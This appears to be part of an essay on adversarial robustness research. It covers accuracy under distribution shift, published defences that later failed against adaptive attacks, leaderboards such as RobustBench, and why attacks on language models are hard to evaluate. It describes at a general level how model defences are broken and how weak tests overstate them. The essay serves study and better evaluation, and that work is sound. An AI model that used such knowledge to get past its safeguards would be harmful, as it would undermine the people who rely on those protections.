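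In both results, robustness research improved capabilities as a side effect. They came after adversarial training was established, so a demand for capability gains can't explain why researchers developed it. That demand might explain some of the interest in reusing it, but so might the usefulness of a better classifier. As with RLHF, how much performance adversarial training loses depends on the test.

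### Changed conditions without an attacker

A classifier also has to cope with unintended changes, such as a new camera or unfamiliar weather. In these cases, safety and capability usually improve together. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared many models on pairs of datasets, one resembling the training data and one collected under different conditions. For most pairs, a model's accuracy on the first dataset closely predicted its accuracy on the second. The relationship was weaker for some pairs, including images of tissue from different hospitals.

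A method can appear to improve robustness just by improving accuracy. Suppose existing models that score 80% on ordinary test data score 62% under new conditions, and those that score 90% score 71%. A new method that scores 90% and 71% is only as robust as its accuracy predicts, while one that scores 80% and 68% does six points better than predicted under new conditions. Researchers call this surplus "effective robustness", and it is a form of differential safety progress.

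*Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies a similar distinction to models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and sound. The more accurate models generally stayed ahead when their inputs were imperfect. But after adjusting for starting accuracy, several of them lost accuracy faster than other models, and very few models did well on both measures. A reviewer who looked only at final accuracy would miss that weakness.

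Some methods sacrifice accuracy under ordinary conditions for reliability under others. A classifier might recognise cows partly by the grass around them, which helps until it is given a picture of a cow on a beach. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) explains that discouraging such shortcuts often lowers accuracy under the original conditions. It recommends that researchers look for features that cause the label and judge models by their accuracy after conditions change.

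General progress will probably bring much of the reliability that products need in unfamiliar conditions, and companies have reason to pay for it, but robustness against a deliberate attacker needs separate work. Safety benchmarks for language models show a similar split between fixed sets of hard questions and attacks aimed at a particular model.

### Published defences that did not hold up

Even reviewers who ask only for a safety gain can do harm if authors can report a gain that isn't real. ICLR 2018 accepted nine defences that were claimed, without a mathematical guarantee, to resist attackers with full access to the model. When Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye and David Wagner re-tested them, six failed completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues was one of the two that withstood the tests. RBC Borealis (2018), a bank's AI research group that counted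 slightly differently, reported that most of the defences had failed before the conference opened.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and all thirteen failed. The researchers had chosen defences that looked interesting, so the result does not estimate the failure rate across the whole field. It is still discouraging, because most of the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence.

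Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, gives three reasons why such papers pass review. Good tests are difficult, qualified reviewers are scarce, and authors have little incentive to test hard. Someone who has spent six months on a defence and then breaks it has a negative result, which Carlini says conferences don't accept. He doesn't accuse authors of cheating. They have limited time, and nobody requires them to spend it trying to break their own defences.

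Carlini estimates that each of the three conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 papers on defences. If half of all reviewers could recognise a poor test and each paper had three reviewers, one paper in eight, or about nine out of 75, would have no reviewer who could recognise one. A 2018 review published by NeurIPS illustrates the shortage of qualified reviewers. Its writer complained about missing error bars but admitted to not being an expert on adversarial attacks.

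Carlini also says that, as far as he can tell, authors can get a defence accepted only by claiming that it works against every kind of attacker, preferably with very high accuracy. He knows of good papers that made narrower claims and were never accepted. This is one expert's impression, without a count of rejected papers, but it is direct testimony that a demand for gains excludes sound safety work. Those gains are in safety scores, so his testimony doesn't support the claim of a tilt toward capability.

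In the conference model, errors in a safety score were random. In robustness research, they make defences look stronger than they are, and researchers partly control them. Suppose ten defences all leave a classifier 45% accurate against a skilled attacker, but the researchers who invented them test with attacks of varying strength and report accuracies from 45% to 80%. A conference that accepts the highest scores will choose the defences tested with the weakest attacks, and the most careful researcher, who reports 45%, will look the least successful.

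A gain can also disappear when researchers tune the baseline properly. Later work on adversarial training found that stopping training at the right moment reduced errors under attack by about eight percentage points. This was enough to match newer methods, including the prominent method TRADES, whose results also depended on stopping early.

### Standard tests and their limits

RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, addresses unreliable testing by running the same automatic attacks on every entry. It ranks models by their accuracy under attack and also lists their accuracy on unaltered images. This is close to the reporting that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Lower accuracy on unaltered images does not lower a model's rank.

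Automatic attacks make weak tests harder to hide, but they can't establish that a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues argue that researchers have to adapt their attacks to each defence and can't fully automate this work. A leaderboard score is therefore an upper limit on a model's accuracy against the best possible attack.

Average scores can hide weaknesses too. Benz and colleagues point out that an attacker can concentrate on the most vulnerable class of images. If a classifier resists 55% of attacks on each of nine classes and 5% on the tenth, its average is 50%, but an attacker who targets the tenth class will succeed 95% of the time.

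The problem also occurs at computer-security conferences. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, reports that a leading one had again accepted a defence that failed, even though the paper's own figures showed that the testing was faulty. Reviewers there should be more used to thinking like attackers, so the difficulty of checking a defence probably matters as much as any one field's preference for high scores.

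### From images to language models

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), a position paper by researchers who work on attacks against language models, argues that the problems in adversarial machine learning have become less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Progress had been slow even on the "toy" problem of small changes to images.

With image classifiers, a tester can state the goal exactly, because a small change to a picture should not change its label. A chatbot has no single task, so its tester has to decide which answers count as harmful, what an attacker may write, and who judges the replies. Groups that choose differently can report very different success rates for the same defence, and authors have more room to find a favourable test.

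The position paper argues that researchers can't easily tell whether a language model is harder to attack than its predecessors. It doesn't count failed defences or show that every model is as easy to attack as earlier ones. This difficulty leaves peer review in a worse position than in 2018, when a few people with a better attack could show within weeks which image defences worked.
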